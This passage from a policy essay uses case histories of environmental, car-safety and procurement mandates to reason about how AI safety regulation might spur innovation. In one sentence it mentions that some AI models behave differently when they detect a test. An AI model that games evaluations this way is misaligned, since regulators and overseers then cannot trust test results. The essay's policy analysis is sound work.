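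- The prospect of a larger market led to more inventions. He counted patents, and used the number of later patents that cited each one as a sign of its importance.

The data supported the first two hypotheses. Investment grew quickly once wind power became profitable, and operators got more electricity from their turbines as they learned where to put them and how to maintain them. The data contradicted the third hypothesis, since patenting declined in the mid-1980s just as investment began to grow rapidly, and the number of the most highly cited patents fell steeply while wind power was becoming a multi-billion-dollar business.

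Almost all of the fall in highly cited patents was in patents for alternatives to the now-dominant design, in which three blades turn on a horizontal axis and face into the wind. Once the industry had settled on this design, an inventor with a radically different turbine had little chance of selling it. Nemet gives two other main reasons for the fall. Investors doubted that the subsidies would last, which discouraged inventions that would take years to pay off. Public research funding and presidential interest in energy also declined during the same period.

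The cuts in research funding weaken the case against demand-pull policy. Governments funded research in the 1970s and then largely switched to subsidising demand, so nobody can tell how inventors would have responded to both at once. The subsidies still led to larger turbines and small improvements to blades, transmissions and controls, which together cut the cost of Californian wind power about tenfold. Early studies had correctly predicted that turbines would need to exceed one megawatt to compete with conventional power, but the industry took three decades to reach that size.

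### Scrubbers and the Clean Air Act

Sulphur dioxide rules had a much stronger effect on invention. Power stations remove the gas with scrubbers, which bring the exhaust into contact with a chemical such as limestone. A scrubber, like a catalytic converter on a car, benefits its owner only by meeting a legal requirement. London had a power station with a scrubber in 1926, but American utilities had almost none before 1970.

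*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied 2,681 American patents on sulphur dioxide control, some from the nineteenth century. The federal government had paid for research since 1955, yet before the late 1960s inventors never filed more than a handful of patents a year. After Congress passed national air standards in 1970, the yearly total never fell below 76. The number of American scrubber vendors rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, although many later merged or left the market.

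Taylor and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the yearly patent counts to compare regulation with public research spending. The timing of laws and regulations explained 39% of the variation in the full set of patents and 64% in a smaller, more carefully selected set. Public research spending explained 4% of the variation in the full set and almost none in the smaller one.

These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers had to judge in which years inventors were likely to be responding to a law, which made a good fit easier to find. Private companies also owned most of the patents, so a patent count misses much of what public research achieved. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power station in Kentucky, which Taylor and colleagues describe as key to the technology now used worldwide. Research money and regulation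 also supported each other, since the EPA spent most heavily in 1975, when utilities were challenging its rules in court and it needed to prove that scrubbers worked. Still, fifteen years of research funding without a strong mandate had produced very little commercial invention.

Inventors also responded to laws that never passed. Patents peaked in 1988, after Congress had tried and failed to tighten the Clean Air Act, and experts told Taylor and colleagues that the expected law was the reason. Companies had developed cheaper "dry" scrubbers for the market they expected. The law that Congress passed in 1990 let utilities meet their limits with low-sulphur coal and a few conventional scrubbers instead, so demand for the dry kind collapsed. Companies that expect an AI law could likewise invest early, but those that prepare for the wrong law will lose money and may be slower to invest next time.

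The strictness of a rule affects which technologies people work on. A 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Washing coal before burning it removes less than 30% of the sulphur, and patents on that method fell sharply once it was no longer enough.

A rule can also be too weak to encourage invention. In *Government Actions and Innovation in Environmental Technology for Power Production*, Taylor, Thornton and colleagues (2006) studied selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Patents rose in the 1970s because companies expected the 1979 federal standard to require the technology. When the government instead set a limit that existing, cheaper controls could meet, patenting collapsed. Patenting recovered around the end of the 1980s, as California introduced limits that gas-fired plants could meet only with catalytic reduction.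 Estimates of the technology's capital cost in California fell from more than $110 per kilowatt in 1982 to $31 or less in 2003.

### Cheaper compliance or cleaner air

An increase in patents doesn't necessarily mean that the equipment protects people better. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, matched patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers that American coal plants installed between 1973 and 1997. He gave each patent a weight that depends on its age in years, s:

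weight = e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

The first part of a patent's weight shrinks as the invention becomes obsolete, and the second grows as engineers learn about it. The weight starts at 0.22, peaks at 0.48 after four years and falls to about 0.13 after twenty. The sum of these weights measures how much useful knowledge was available when a plant installed its scrubber. The table gives the estimated effect of one average patent after four years.

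| | Patents from before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in share of sulphur dioxide removed | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Reduction in yearly operating cost per scrubber | $4,077 | $6,445 |

A scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run, so one patent saved very little at any single plant. But Popp values the lifetime savings from an average pre-1990 patent at about $6 million across the 174 plants in his cost analysis, well above the $1.5 million typically spent on research per patent. These older patents had almost no effect on how much pollution the scrubbers removed, while each year's worth of patents from the 1990s improved removal by about 1.6 percentage points.

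Popp argues that the law changed how much a better scrubber was worth to its owner. Under the 1977 amendments, most new coal plants had to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, and owners gained nothing by removing more. Of the scrubbers installed under that rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. The 1990 law replaced the requirement with tradable permits, one for each ton emitted. A plant that would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber needs 5,000 fewer permits if it removes 95% instead of 90%. At $100 a permit, about the price in the mid-1990s, this is worth $500,000 a year. Almost three quarters of the scrubbers in Popp's 1990s group removed at least 95%.

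Taylor and colleagues disagree that permit trading was better for innovation. By their account, the best scrubbers could already remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and most of the improvement in cost and performance came before the 1990 law. Their findings are compatible with Popp's if manufacturers could build better scrubbers in the 1980s but American plants had no reason to buy them. Popp considered whether the older inventions were slow to spread, but found almost no effect on removal even assuming a 17-year delay. His result for the 1990s is less certain because it rests on only 26 scrubbers and other conditions changed in the same years.

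Permit trading also reduced the market for scrubbers. In 1995, utilities achieved more than half of their emission reductions by switching fuel, mainly to low-sulphur coal. Similarly, an AI developer that had to limit dangerous uses might restrict who can use a model instead of paying for a better safeguard. That would make the public safer without creating demand for companies that sell safeguards.

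### Why wind and scrubbers had different results

Part of the difference comes from how much the products are worth without a law. Electricity from a wind turbine has a market price, so people had reasons to invent turbines before California's subsidies began. Scrubbers had almost no private value, so patenting started near zero and regulation was almost certain to increase it. Among AI safety techniques, work that makes a chatbot more accurate is more like a turbine, while an intrusive outside audit is more like a scrubber.

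The policies also differed in what they required of the technology. California's wind subsidies rewarded companies for installing existing turbine designs, which gave them little reason to wait for a new one. The sulphur rules became stricter in stages, and the 1979 standard ruled out the weakest method. The sulphur rules also applied nationally and had the force of law, while investors knew that the wind tax credits could expire. Taylor, Thornton and colleagues conclude that state renewable standards give inventors a steadier market than tax credits do.

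Some technologies may respond better to demand than others. *Technology Life-Cycles in the Energy Sector* (Huenteler et al.) found that solar panels developed like mass-produced goods and wind turbines like complex systems with many interacting parts. Research on networks of inventors found that demand policies enlarged the solar network, while research funding did more for wind. A safeguard that has to work inside one developer's model and software is probably more like a turbine than a solar panel. If so, a mandate for it would also need research funding.

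Patent counts also miss some kinds of progress. Operators who learn to place turbines better rarely patent what they have learned. Chinese manufacturers lowered the cost of existing turbine designs while taking out very few patents abroad. Experience also made scrubbers cheaper to run. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 American plants and found that operating costs fell by 17% each time the total amount of electricity from plants with scrubbers doubled, so three doublings reduced them by about 43%. Part of the reason was that utilities replaced general boiler staff with people trained in the chemistry.

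Patents would be an even worse measure of invention in AI safety, because developers publish much of their safety research as papers and keep some of it secret. A researcher studying whether an AI law had encouraged invention would need other evidence, such as the cost of running a safeguard before and after the law, or how long expert attackers take to get past it.

### What a safety quota would count

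Both mandates depended on measurement. A meter records each megawatt-hour, and an instrument in a chimney can measure sulphur dioxide. One megawatt-hour of wind power is much like another, so a state can add them up and let companies trade them, but most AI safety properties have no comparable unit.

The best-known proposal for an AI safety quota is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. An auditor could easily add up the spending but would have to decide which projects count. Under a one-third rule, a developer that spends $300 million of a $6 billion research budget on safety would have to spend another $1.7 billion. It could start new projects or relabel existing work on product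 reliability. For example, it could truthfully report its work on human feedback as safety research.

Renewable standards have had the same problem on a smaller scale. California's standard was 20% of electricity sales in 2010, but Deschenes and colleagues put the effective requirement at about 17%, because some existing plants counted towards it. States also differ on whether hydropower and nuclear power qualify. An AI quota would have a much vaguer definition of what counts, and every developer would have reason to argue for a broad one.

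A spending quota also gives developers no reason to make safety cheaper. A developer that must spend $2 billion saves nothing by finding a method that costs half as much, because it has to spend the rest on something else that counts toward the quota. Scrubber rules, by contrast, required a result, so a utility that found a cheaper way to achieve it kept the savings, and Popp's data show that operating costs fell.

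Counting computing power would have similar problems. Data centres can record how many hours their chips run, but not whether the work made anyone safer. A public quota would at least have made it harder for OpenAI to give its safety team so much less computing power than it had promised.

A quota could instead measure how widely a developer uses a technique, such as the share of users' requests that pass through a filter or the share of security software with a mathematical proof. An inspector could check these figures fairly easily. A state that gets 95% of its electricity from renewable sources has achieved most of the possible reduction in emissions. But 95% coverage is worth much less in security, because an attacker who knows about the gap will use the other 5% of requests. For protection against deliberate misuse, a rule that every request must pass through the filter makes more sense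 than a quota, though it would not ensure that the filter works well.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a tonne of sulphur would be the harm itself. Regulators could measure common failures, such as false answers, from large samples of ordinary use and set stricter limits on them over time, but catastrophes would be too rare to measure this way. If five developers each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be about one every ten years on average. If safety work cut each developer's chance to 1%, there would be about one every twenty years. A regulator would need many decades of data to tell these rates apart, so it could not issue tradable certificates for the improvement.

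Test scores are the obvious substitute for emissions readings, and a performance standard could use them for some narrow abilities. However, some models behave differently when they detect a test, whereas a meter does not change how much sulphur a power station emits. A fixed pass mark would also recreate the problem with the 90% scrubber rule, since developers would look for the cheapest way to pass and have no reason to do better. Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards about every five years so that companies expect them to tighten, but AI changes too quickly for that interval. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro without its filter scored nearly three times as high on the company's hacking test as the model it replaced.

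## Case histories of emission controls and airbags in cars

The American car industry of the 1960s resembled frontier AI more closely than the power industry did. Four companies made almost all American cars, and outside firms developed some of the devices for reducing their emissions. Buyers had little reason to pay for these devices, because one car's exhaust makes almost no difference to the air its owner breathes. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that customers would not choose to spend more on a cleaner car, so the government had to shape the market.

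### California's two-device rule

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943, and by 1955 scientists agreed that car exhaust was a major cause. In 1953 a county supervisor, Kenneth Hahn, asked whether the county could require control devices on new cars. The county's lawyer replied that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. California later wrote a similar condition into state law. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed history on a car enthusiasts' website, gives the sequence:

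1. In December 1959 state health officials announced exhaust limits that would cut hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 80% and carbon monoxide by 60%.
2. In 1960 the legislature created a board to test control devices. The limits would bind new cars one year after the board had approved at least two.
3. In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from outside firms.
4. Most new cars then had to meet the limits from the 1966 model year.

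The state required carmakers to install a device only once the board had approved two, so that the first inventor would not get a monopoly. But this gave carmakers a reason to hold back their own work. By March 1962 Chrysler's engineers knew they could meet the limits cheaply with a leaner fuel mixture and different spark timing. Chrysler did not apply for approval until October 1963, and its rivals criticised it privately for testing the system on customers' cars. In January 1964 a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the carmakers' trade body, adopted the goal of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. Two months later the committee's secretary advised the association's managing director to "shrug it off or ignore it" for a month or two and see what the board decided.

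Outside firms had no such reason to wait. All four applied during 1961 and approval took about three years, according to the board's resolutions, which the carmakers' lawyers reprinted in a *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971). TIME's *Autos* column put their combined spending at about $20 million. Three of the devices were catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to turn pollutants into less harmful gases, and the fourth burned the exhaust at high temperature. The makers estimated the installed price at £18 to £43 (about $50 to $120 at the time), according to Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*.

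In August 1964, two months after the approvals, the four big carmakers told the board that they could equip most of their 1966 models after all. They used their own systems, mainly air pumps that helped the exhaust burn more completely, and no carmaker ever fitted any of the four outside devices to a new car. The suppliers' $20 million therefore seems to have brought compliance forward by one model year.

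The suppliers did no better with used cars. The board had approved one of the devices for older vehicles, but the legislature capped the installed price at $65. Louis Fuller, a Los Angeles official, recalled that the device cost about $85 to $90. Another supplier, Norris Thermador, had talked of meeting the $65 price but, by Fuller's account, hesitated to spend millions of dollars on production without knowing what the legislature would do next. The AI start-up in the earlier example would have the same worry.

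The first controls also worked poorly on the road. When the board tested 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded at least one limit. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which California did not yet regulate, had risen. Carmakers blamed poor maintenance. During the 1967 model year, some of them replaced their air pumps with Chrysler's cheaper adjustments. California's health department concluded that, by rejecting outside technology, the industry had removed much of its own incentive to improve the devices.

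A similar trigger in an AI law would let suppliers prove that a safeguard is feasible, which a regulator may not be able to do alone. The law would need to provide payment for the proof, perhaps as a prize, because developers could respond by building their own version of the safeguard. AI suppliers would also find it harder to reach the approval stage, because an outside firm cannot fit a safeguard inside a closed frontier model without the developer's help, whereas anyone could buy a Chevrolet and bolt a converter to it.

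### The antitrust case

The carmakers agreed in 1955 to share emission-control technology without charging one another royalties. In 1958 an association committee endorsed a single announcement and a uniform adoption date for any device, so that no company would gain "competitive publicity advantages". In late 1959 the association announced that all new cars in California would have a crankcase valve by 1961. The valve, which cost buyers about $10, sends fuel vapour that leaks past the pistons back into the engine to burn. American Motors admitted in an internal memo that the association had timed the offer to slow regulation.

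Public purchasing briefly upset this arrangement. In January 1964 Los Angeles County said it would buy only Chryslers with the new exhaust package for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", and Ford soon began fitting exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to the county. The fleet was tiny by Ford's standards, but Ford did not want a competitor to get the credit.

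The US Justice Department sued the four carmakers and their association in January 1969. According to TIME's *Autos* column on the case, it accused them of these acts:

- They agreed to delay the crankcase valve nationally by a year.
- They falsely called exhaust controls on all 1966 models technologically impossible.
- They used the sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for patents.

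The companies denied wrongdoing. In September the two sides announced a settlement, which a judge approved the following month. The carmakers did not have to admit anything, but the settlement ended their sharing agreement and barred them from exchanging emission-control technology or coordinating publicity about it. It also barred them from presenting a united position to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

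No court decided how much delay the agreement caused. The judge sealed the grand jury's records, and the plaintiffs in later private lawsuits conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, as the opinion in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* notes. The memos are strong evidence that the companies wanted to delay controls, but weaker evidence that customers would have had them sooner without the agreement.

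The agreement also had a benefit, since free licences allowed American Motors to use Chrysler's package. AI developers that share safety research can spread good techniques in the same way. If they also agreed on when to adopt those techniques, they would lose the kind of rivalry that made Ford respond to Chrysler.

### The 1970 Clean Air Act

In 1970 Congress stopped waiting for approved devices and required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. This was a technology-forcing standard, a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, said that industries would have "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". In July 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)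 reported that nobody had yet identified the system that would meet the 1975 limits.

Carmakers faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that violated the standard, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). The EPA later estimated that the full 90% reduction cost about $746 per car. A carmaker comparing only these two sums would comply if it thought the chance of paying the maximum fine was above about 7.5%.

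The fine was a much less credible threat to the whole industry. A company that sold a million illegal cars would owe up to $10 billion, and few politicians would have bankrupted a major employer to collect it. Carmakers therefore had some reason to bet on a delay. Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors (GM) and Ford did, and some people suspected it of stalling.

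The strategy partly worked. The law let the EPA postpone the deadlines by one year if companies had made a good-faith effort to meet them. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused five companies' requests for a delay in May 1972, but a federal appeals court told him to reconsider, and he granted the delay in 1973. In 1977, Congress postponed the full limits again and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

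The law still changed almost every new car within a few years. The table combines the federal limits listed by Chen and colleagues with sales shares from the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

| Model year | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) | Nitrogen oxides (grams per mile) | Cars with no catalyst | Cars with two-way catalyst | Cars with three-way catalyst or fuel injection |
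|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 94% | 5% |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 31% | 69% |

A two-way catalyst passes the exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen. Lead damages the catalyst, so cars with catalysts needed unleaded petrol. A three-way catalyst also removes nitrogen oxides, but it works properly only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel within a very narrow range. Carmakers had to add oxygen sensors and onboard computers to control this ratio.

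Adoption of catalytic converters closely followed the limits, including the temporary ones. When Ruckelshaus granted the delay, he set interim limits for 1975 that still halved hydrocarbons and nearly halved carbon monoxide. TIME reported that he expected carmakers to need catalysts on only 10% of the 1975 cars sold outside California. Carmakers fitted them to about four fifths of all new cars. One likely reason is that earlier controls had relied heavily on adjusting the engine, which made cars use more fuel and run less smoothly, whereas a converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine.

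Chen and colleagues found that regulators usually underestimated costs and carmakers usually overestimated them by a wider margin. The equipment added roughly $875 to $1,350 (in 2002 dollars) to the cost of making a 1981 car, but prices did not clearly rise by that amount, and total sales changed little. AI developers' forecasts of what a safety rule would cost them deserve similar caution, because developers also have a reason to exaggerate.

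### Who did the inventing

*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) examined 2,098 American patents on car emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. It used the estimated cost of control equipment to measure how strict the rules were, and tested whether stricter rules went with more patents in each of seven periods. The link was positive for both carmakers and their suppliers in 1970–73 and 1990–93, just after Congress had passed its two most demanding laws. Patenting fell in the late 1970s, although the strictest limits had yet to take effect. The industry may already have done much of the inventing, and Congress had just relaxed the timetable.

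They then tested whether the law had helped American companies more than foreign ones, using data on six leading American firms and allowing for the number of patents that foreign firms were filing in the same field. The effect remained for 1970–73 but disappeared for the 1990s. American firms became more inventive than their foreign rivals for about four years, when American standards were among the strictest in the world. The study does not show that these firms sold more cars or earned more money as a result.

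The finding also depends on the choice of statistical model. In a companion paper in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) estimated a single average effect for the whole period and found no significant link between compliance costs and emission-control patents. They argue that the average hid the effect because it included the 1980s, when limits hardly changed. That is plausible, but dividing the data into seven periods also makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance.

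Outside suppliers did much better under the federal law than they had under California's. The catalyst company Engelhard and the glassmaker Corning became the American carmakers' main partners. W. R. Grace and Universal Oil Products, both among the six American firms in the patent study, had helped develop converters that the carmakers rejected in 1964. The carmakers could meet the limits at that time by modifying their engines, so they did not need outside products. Engine changes alone could not easily deliver the 90% reduction that the federal law required, just as washing coal could not meet the 1979 scrubber standard. AI safety suppliers would probably also sell more if a standard required more than developers could achieve with small changes of their own.

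### Airbags

Airbags protect the people who pay for them, so they should have needed less legal pressure than catalytic converters. By 1970 roughly four in five vehicles had seat belts, but only 25% to 30% of motorists wore them. The federal agency responsible for car safety, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, therefore ordered "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. Front seats had to have it by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. The rule set a performance standard, under which a dummy had to come through a 30-mile-an-hour frontal crash without certain injuries. Officials made clear that they expected carmakers to use airbags.

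Airbag technology was further along than the catalyst had been in 1970. GM fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973 and ordered sensors for 100,000 more cars. It then offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976, but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. After that, GM joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

By then the government had begun to weaken its requirement for passive protection. In 1971 it allowed carmakers to install an ignition interlock instead, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require it. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, chose voluntary airbag trials over a mandate. His successor, Brock Adams, ordered passive protection again in 1977, starting with the 1982 models, but the Reagan administration revoked that order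 in 1981.

Insurers, who pay for injuries, went to court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had repealed the rule arbitrarily. The agency had justified the repeal on the grounds that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts, which owners could detach. All nine justices agreed that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags instead. The ruling forced the government to decide again and give better reasons, but it did not order anyone to install airbags.

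In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models. She promised to drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws, but the states did not reach that threshold.

In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, also ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag. That was half as many airbag cars as GM had sold in three years, but well under 0.1% of the cars Americans bought in a year. The order gave Ford a guaranteed sale and experience making airbag cars. The order's separate effect is hard to estimate because Ford was also preparing for Dole's rule.

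Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in all its American-made cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them more widely in 1989. The political scientist John Graham, whose work Lee and colleagues discuss in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, attributes this mainly to customers becoming more willing to pay for safety. Public crash-test ratings may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues give regulation more credit, because higher compliance costs were associated with more airbag patents. But their cost measure also rises when carmakers install more airbags for commercial reasons, so the association doesn't show which explanation is right.

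Both explanations are probably partly right. Dole's rule required carmakers to install some kind of automatic protection, and airbags were easier to sell than automatic belts, which many drivers disliked. In 1991 Congress removed the choice by requiring airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s.

The delay was very expensive for suppliers. If a company's investors required a 20% annual return, $1 it expected in 1973 but received in 1988 would have been worth about 6.5 cents in 1973.

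### Why converters spread faster

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how regulators carried out the two policies greatly affected the results. In an earlier version of the argument, they stress who could grant delays. Congress had written the emission limits and deadlines into law, so the EPA could grant at most one extra year. The safety agency had set its own deadline and could change it, so carmakers had more to gain by lobbying or suing the agency. A new Secretary of Transportation could also reverse a predecessor's decision.

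Courts weakened the safety agency further. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst describe how it lost heavily in lawsuits over new rules, while judges readily upheld its recalls of defective cars. By the mid-1980s it had largely given up making rules and concentrated on recalls.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat both technologies as ready by their deadlines. A carmaker that can build 1,000 airbag cars for a trial may still be far from making a million reliable ones, and some people worried that airbags could injure occupants sitting out of position. But the three-way catalyst was not ready for mass production in the early 1970s either, so technical difficulty alone does not explain the gap between the two cases.

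The temporary requirements probably mattered more. The EPA gave carmakers another year, but they still had to meet limits that made converters the best choice for most cars. When the safety agency postponed its rule, carmakers could go on selling cars without airbags. A delay in an AI law would likewise do less damage if developers had to meet a weaker version in the meantime.

Drivers also didn't have to do anything for the catalytic converter to work, whereas the seat-belt interlock annoyed them every time they forgot to buckle up. Similarly, when California tried to make owners fit crankcase valves to their used cars, the public objected so strongly that the state restricted the requirement within months. A rule is much easier to enforce on a few manufacturers than on millions of drivers, and an AI rule aimed at developers would share that advantage.

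Two cases are too few to determine which of these differences mattered most, since all of them were present at once. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because writers tend to choose mandates that succeeded or failed dramatically, and lawsuits have left unusually good records of this industry. More fundamentally, nobody knows what American carmakers would have done in the 1970s without the Clean Air Act. Some might have adopted converters anyway as other countries tightened their own rules.

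Ford's behaviour in 1964 comes closest to showing what a carmaker did without a rule. The industry had voluntarily fitted crankcase valves to new cars nationwide from the 1963 models. Ate Up With Motor reports that Ford then removed them from most of its cars, except the Thunderbird, the Lincoln Continental and cars bound for states that required them by law. Ford was therefore selling the same models with and without the valve in the same year, and state laws almost certainly explain the difference. Ford brought the valve back nationwide in March 1965, after engineers had improved the design, although no federal rule yet required it.

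## What happened when governments bought first or promised to buy

The federal order for about 5,000 cars with airbags was tiny compared with the American car market. In other industries the government has been the largest customer for a new product, and sometimes the only one. Its orders can keep a supplier in business while the product is still too expensive or unfamiliar for anyone else, but they start a market only if private customers later buy the product too.

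### Integrated circuits for missiles and Apollo

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. The first ones were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Few companies had reason to pay that much, but low weight and power consumption mattered a great deal in missiles and spacecraft. In a 1961 demonstration for the Air Force, 587 integrated circuits from Texas Instruments did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts.

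Two programmes then bought circuits in large numbers. NASA's Apollo guidance computers contained about 4,000 each, and the programme used 200,000 at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. By 1965 the Air Force's Minuteman II missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer. Its guidance contractor bought $16 million worth that year, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), or about a fifth of all American shipments.

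The economist John Tilton estimated how much of the industry's output went to the federal government. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Total shipments | Federal purchases | Other purchases | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Electronics World put the military share for 1964 lower, at about 65%, perhaps because Tilton also counted civilian agencies such as NASA. By either figure, the government was the main customer. Its purchases kept growing after 1964, and its share fell only because private demand grew much faster.

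Early orders helped suppliers mainly by giving them practice. Chip makers discard many defective circuits at first, but the share of good ones rises with experience. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit fell by 32% each time total output doubled. If early integrated circuits followed the same pattern, three doublings would have cut the price of a $25 circuit to about $8. The military also paid suppliers while work was in progress, and it wanted at least two suppliers for each part, which spread know-how between competing firms.

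Private customers could use the circuits the government had paid for, because military buyers and computer makers both wanted circuits that were small, reliable and used little power. The armed services had each funded their own method of shrinking electronics, but they bought a different design that Texas Instruments and Fairchild had developed. If the services had insisted on their own methods, the suppliers might have had little to sell to anyone else.

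This case has no comparison group. Computer makers would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually without the government orders, since companies had invented them largely without government research money. Calculator makers were the first market for a later advance, the microprocessor, and the military played no significant role. The government orders probably sped up the adoption of integrated circuits, but nobody can say by how many years.

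### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compares cities that had a purchasing rule with similar cities that did not. From 2001, some Californian cities began to require new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. Almost all of them chose LEED, a private certification that awards points for features such as water efficiency and bicycle racks. The rules in the study did not apply to private developers.

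They matched 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. For each year a city had its rule, private developers there registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities. The average city in the matched sample had only 7.4 private registrations by 2008. City governments registered about 0.56 more buildings a year, so each extra public building went with nearly four extra private ones.

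Simcoe and Toffel think the rules ended a deadlock. Developers hesitated to commit to a standard that few local architects and builders understood, and those professionals had little reason to train for buildings that nobody had ordered. A city's own projects gave them a reason, and about nine more professionals a year earned LEED accreditation in cities with a rule than in matched cities without one. Environmentally minded cities did not respond most strongly, though they should have if the rules had simply made people aware of LEED, which is the main alternative explanation.

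The evidence of cause and effect is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because cities chose whether to adopt a rule. When Simcoe and Toffel compared growth in each city before and after adoption, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. They found a significant effect in 80 neighbouring cities that had no rule, where private registrations ran about 12% above the average for each year of a neighbour's rule. But professionals in those cities were already earning accreditation unusually fast before the rules began. They may have been responding to public debate about a coming rule, or the whole region may have been changing anyway.

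Conditions also favoured this policy. Government at all levels pays for about 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, so builders take public customers seriously. Tenants pay 3% to 5% more rent for certified buildings, and the extra design work and paperwork cost only about $30,000 for a typical project. LEED was new, and the industry had not settled on a standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government buys little, customers gain little directly or standards are already mature.

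Their data end in 2008, shortly before California began regulating private buildings statewide, so they cannot show whether private demand would have lasted on its own. LEED certification also rewards design features more than measured energy use, and some certified buildings may save no energy.

AI developers and outside auditors may be in a similar deadlock, with too few trained auditors because too few developers order audits. Public contracts that required audits could help end it, but audits don't give AI developers a benefit as dependable as higher rent.

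### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department's attempt to create a market for secure computers is a closer precedent for AI safety. The product was complex software, customers could not easily judge its quality, and officials hoped that government demand would change what everyone bought.

The problem began in the late 1960s, when several people started to share one computer. The Air Force wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without security clearance also used. An official study concluded that the technology of the time could not do this safely, and a 1972 report estimated that doing without secure systems cost $100 million a year. The Defense Department at first paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria, rate commercial products against them and rely on computer companies to supply what it needed.

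*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the fullest account of what followed. Lipner took part as a reviewer of the criteria and later led Microsoft's programme for writing secure software. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The table combines Lipner's history with class descriptions from *The Orange Book*, a short online guide. The examples are systems that officials had in mind in 1982, and the counts include repeat evaluations of updated products.

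| Class | Main requirement added | Example from 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | Any unevaluated product | – |
| C1 | Users control who can open their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | A record of users' actions, and no leftover data from deleted files | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | A military version of a Honeywell system | 28 |
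| B2 | Stricter design, and a way for users to be sure they are dealing with the real system | Multics, an operating system that began as research | 6 |
| B3 | Protection against covert channels, which are indirect ways to leak information | A planned version of Multics | 5 |
| A1 | A mathematically precise specification of the design | SCOMP, a secure minicomputer | 4 |

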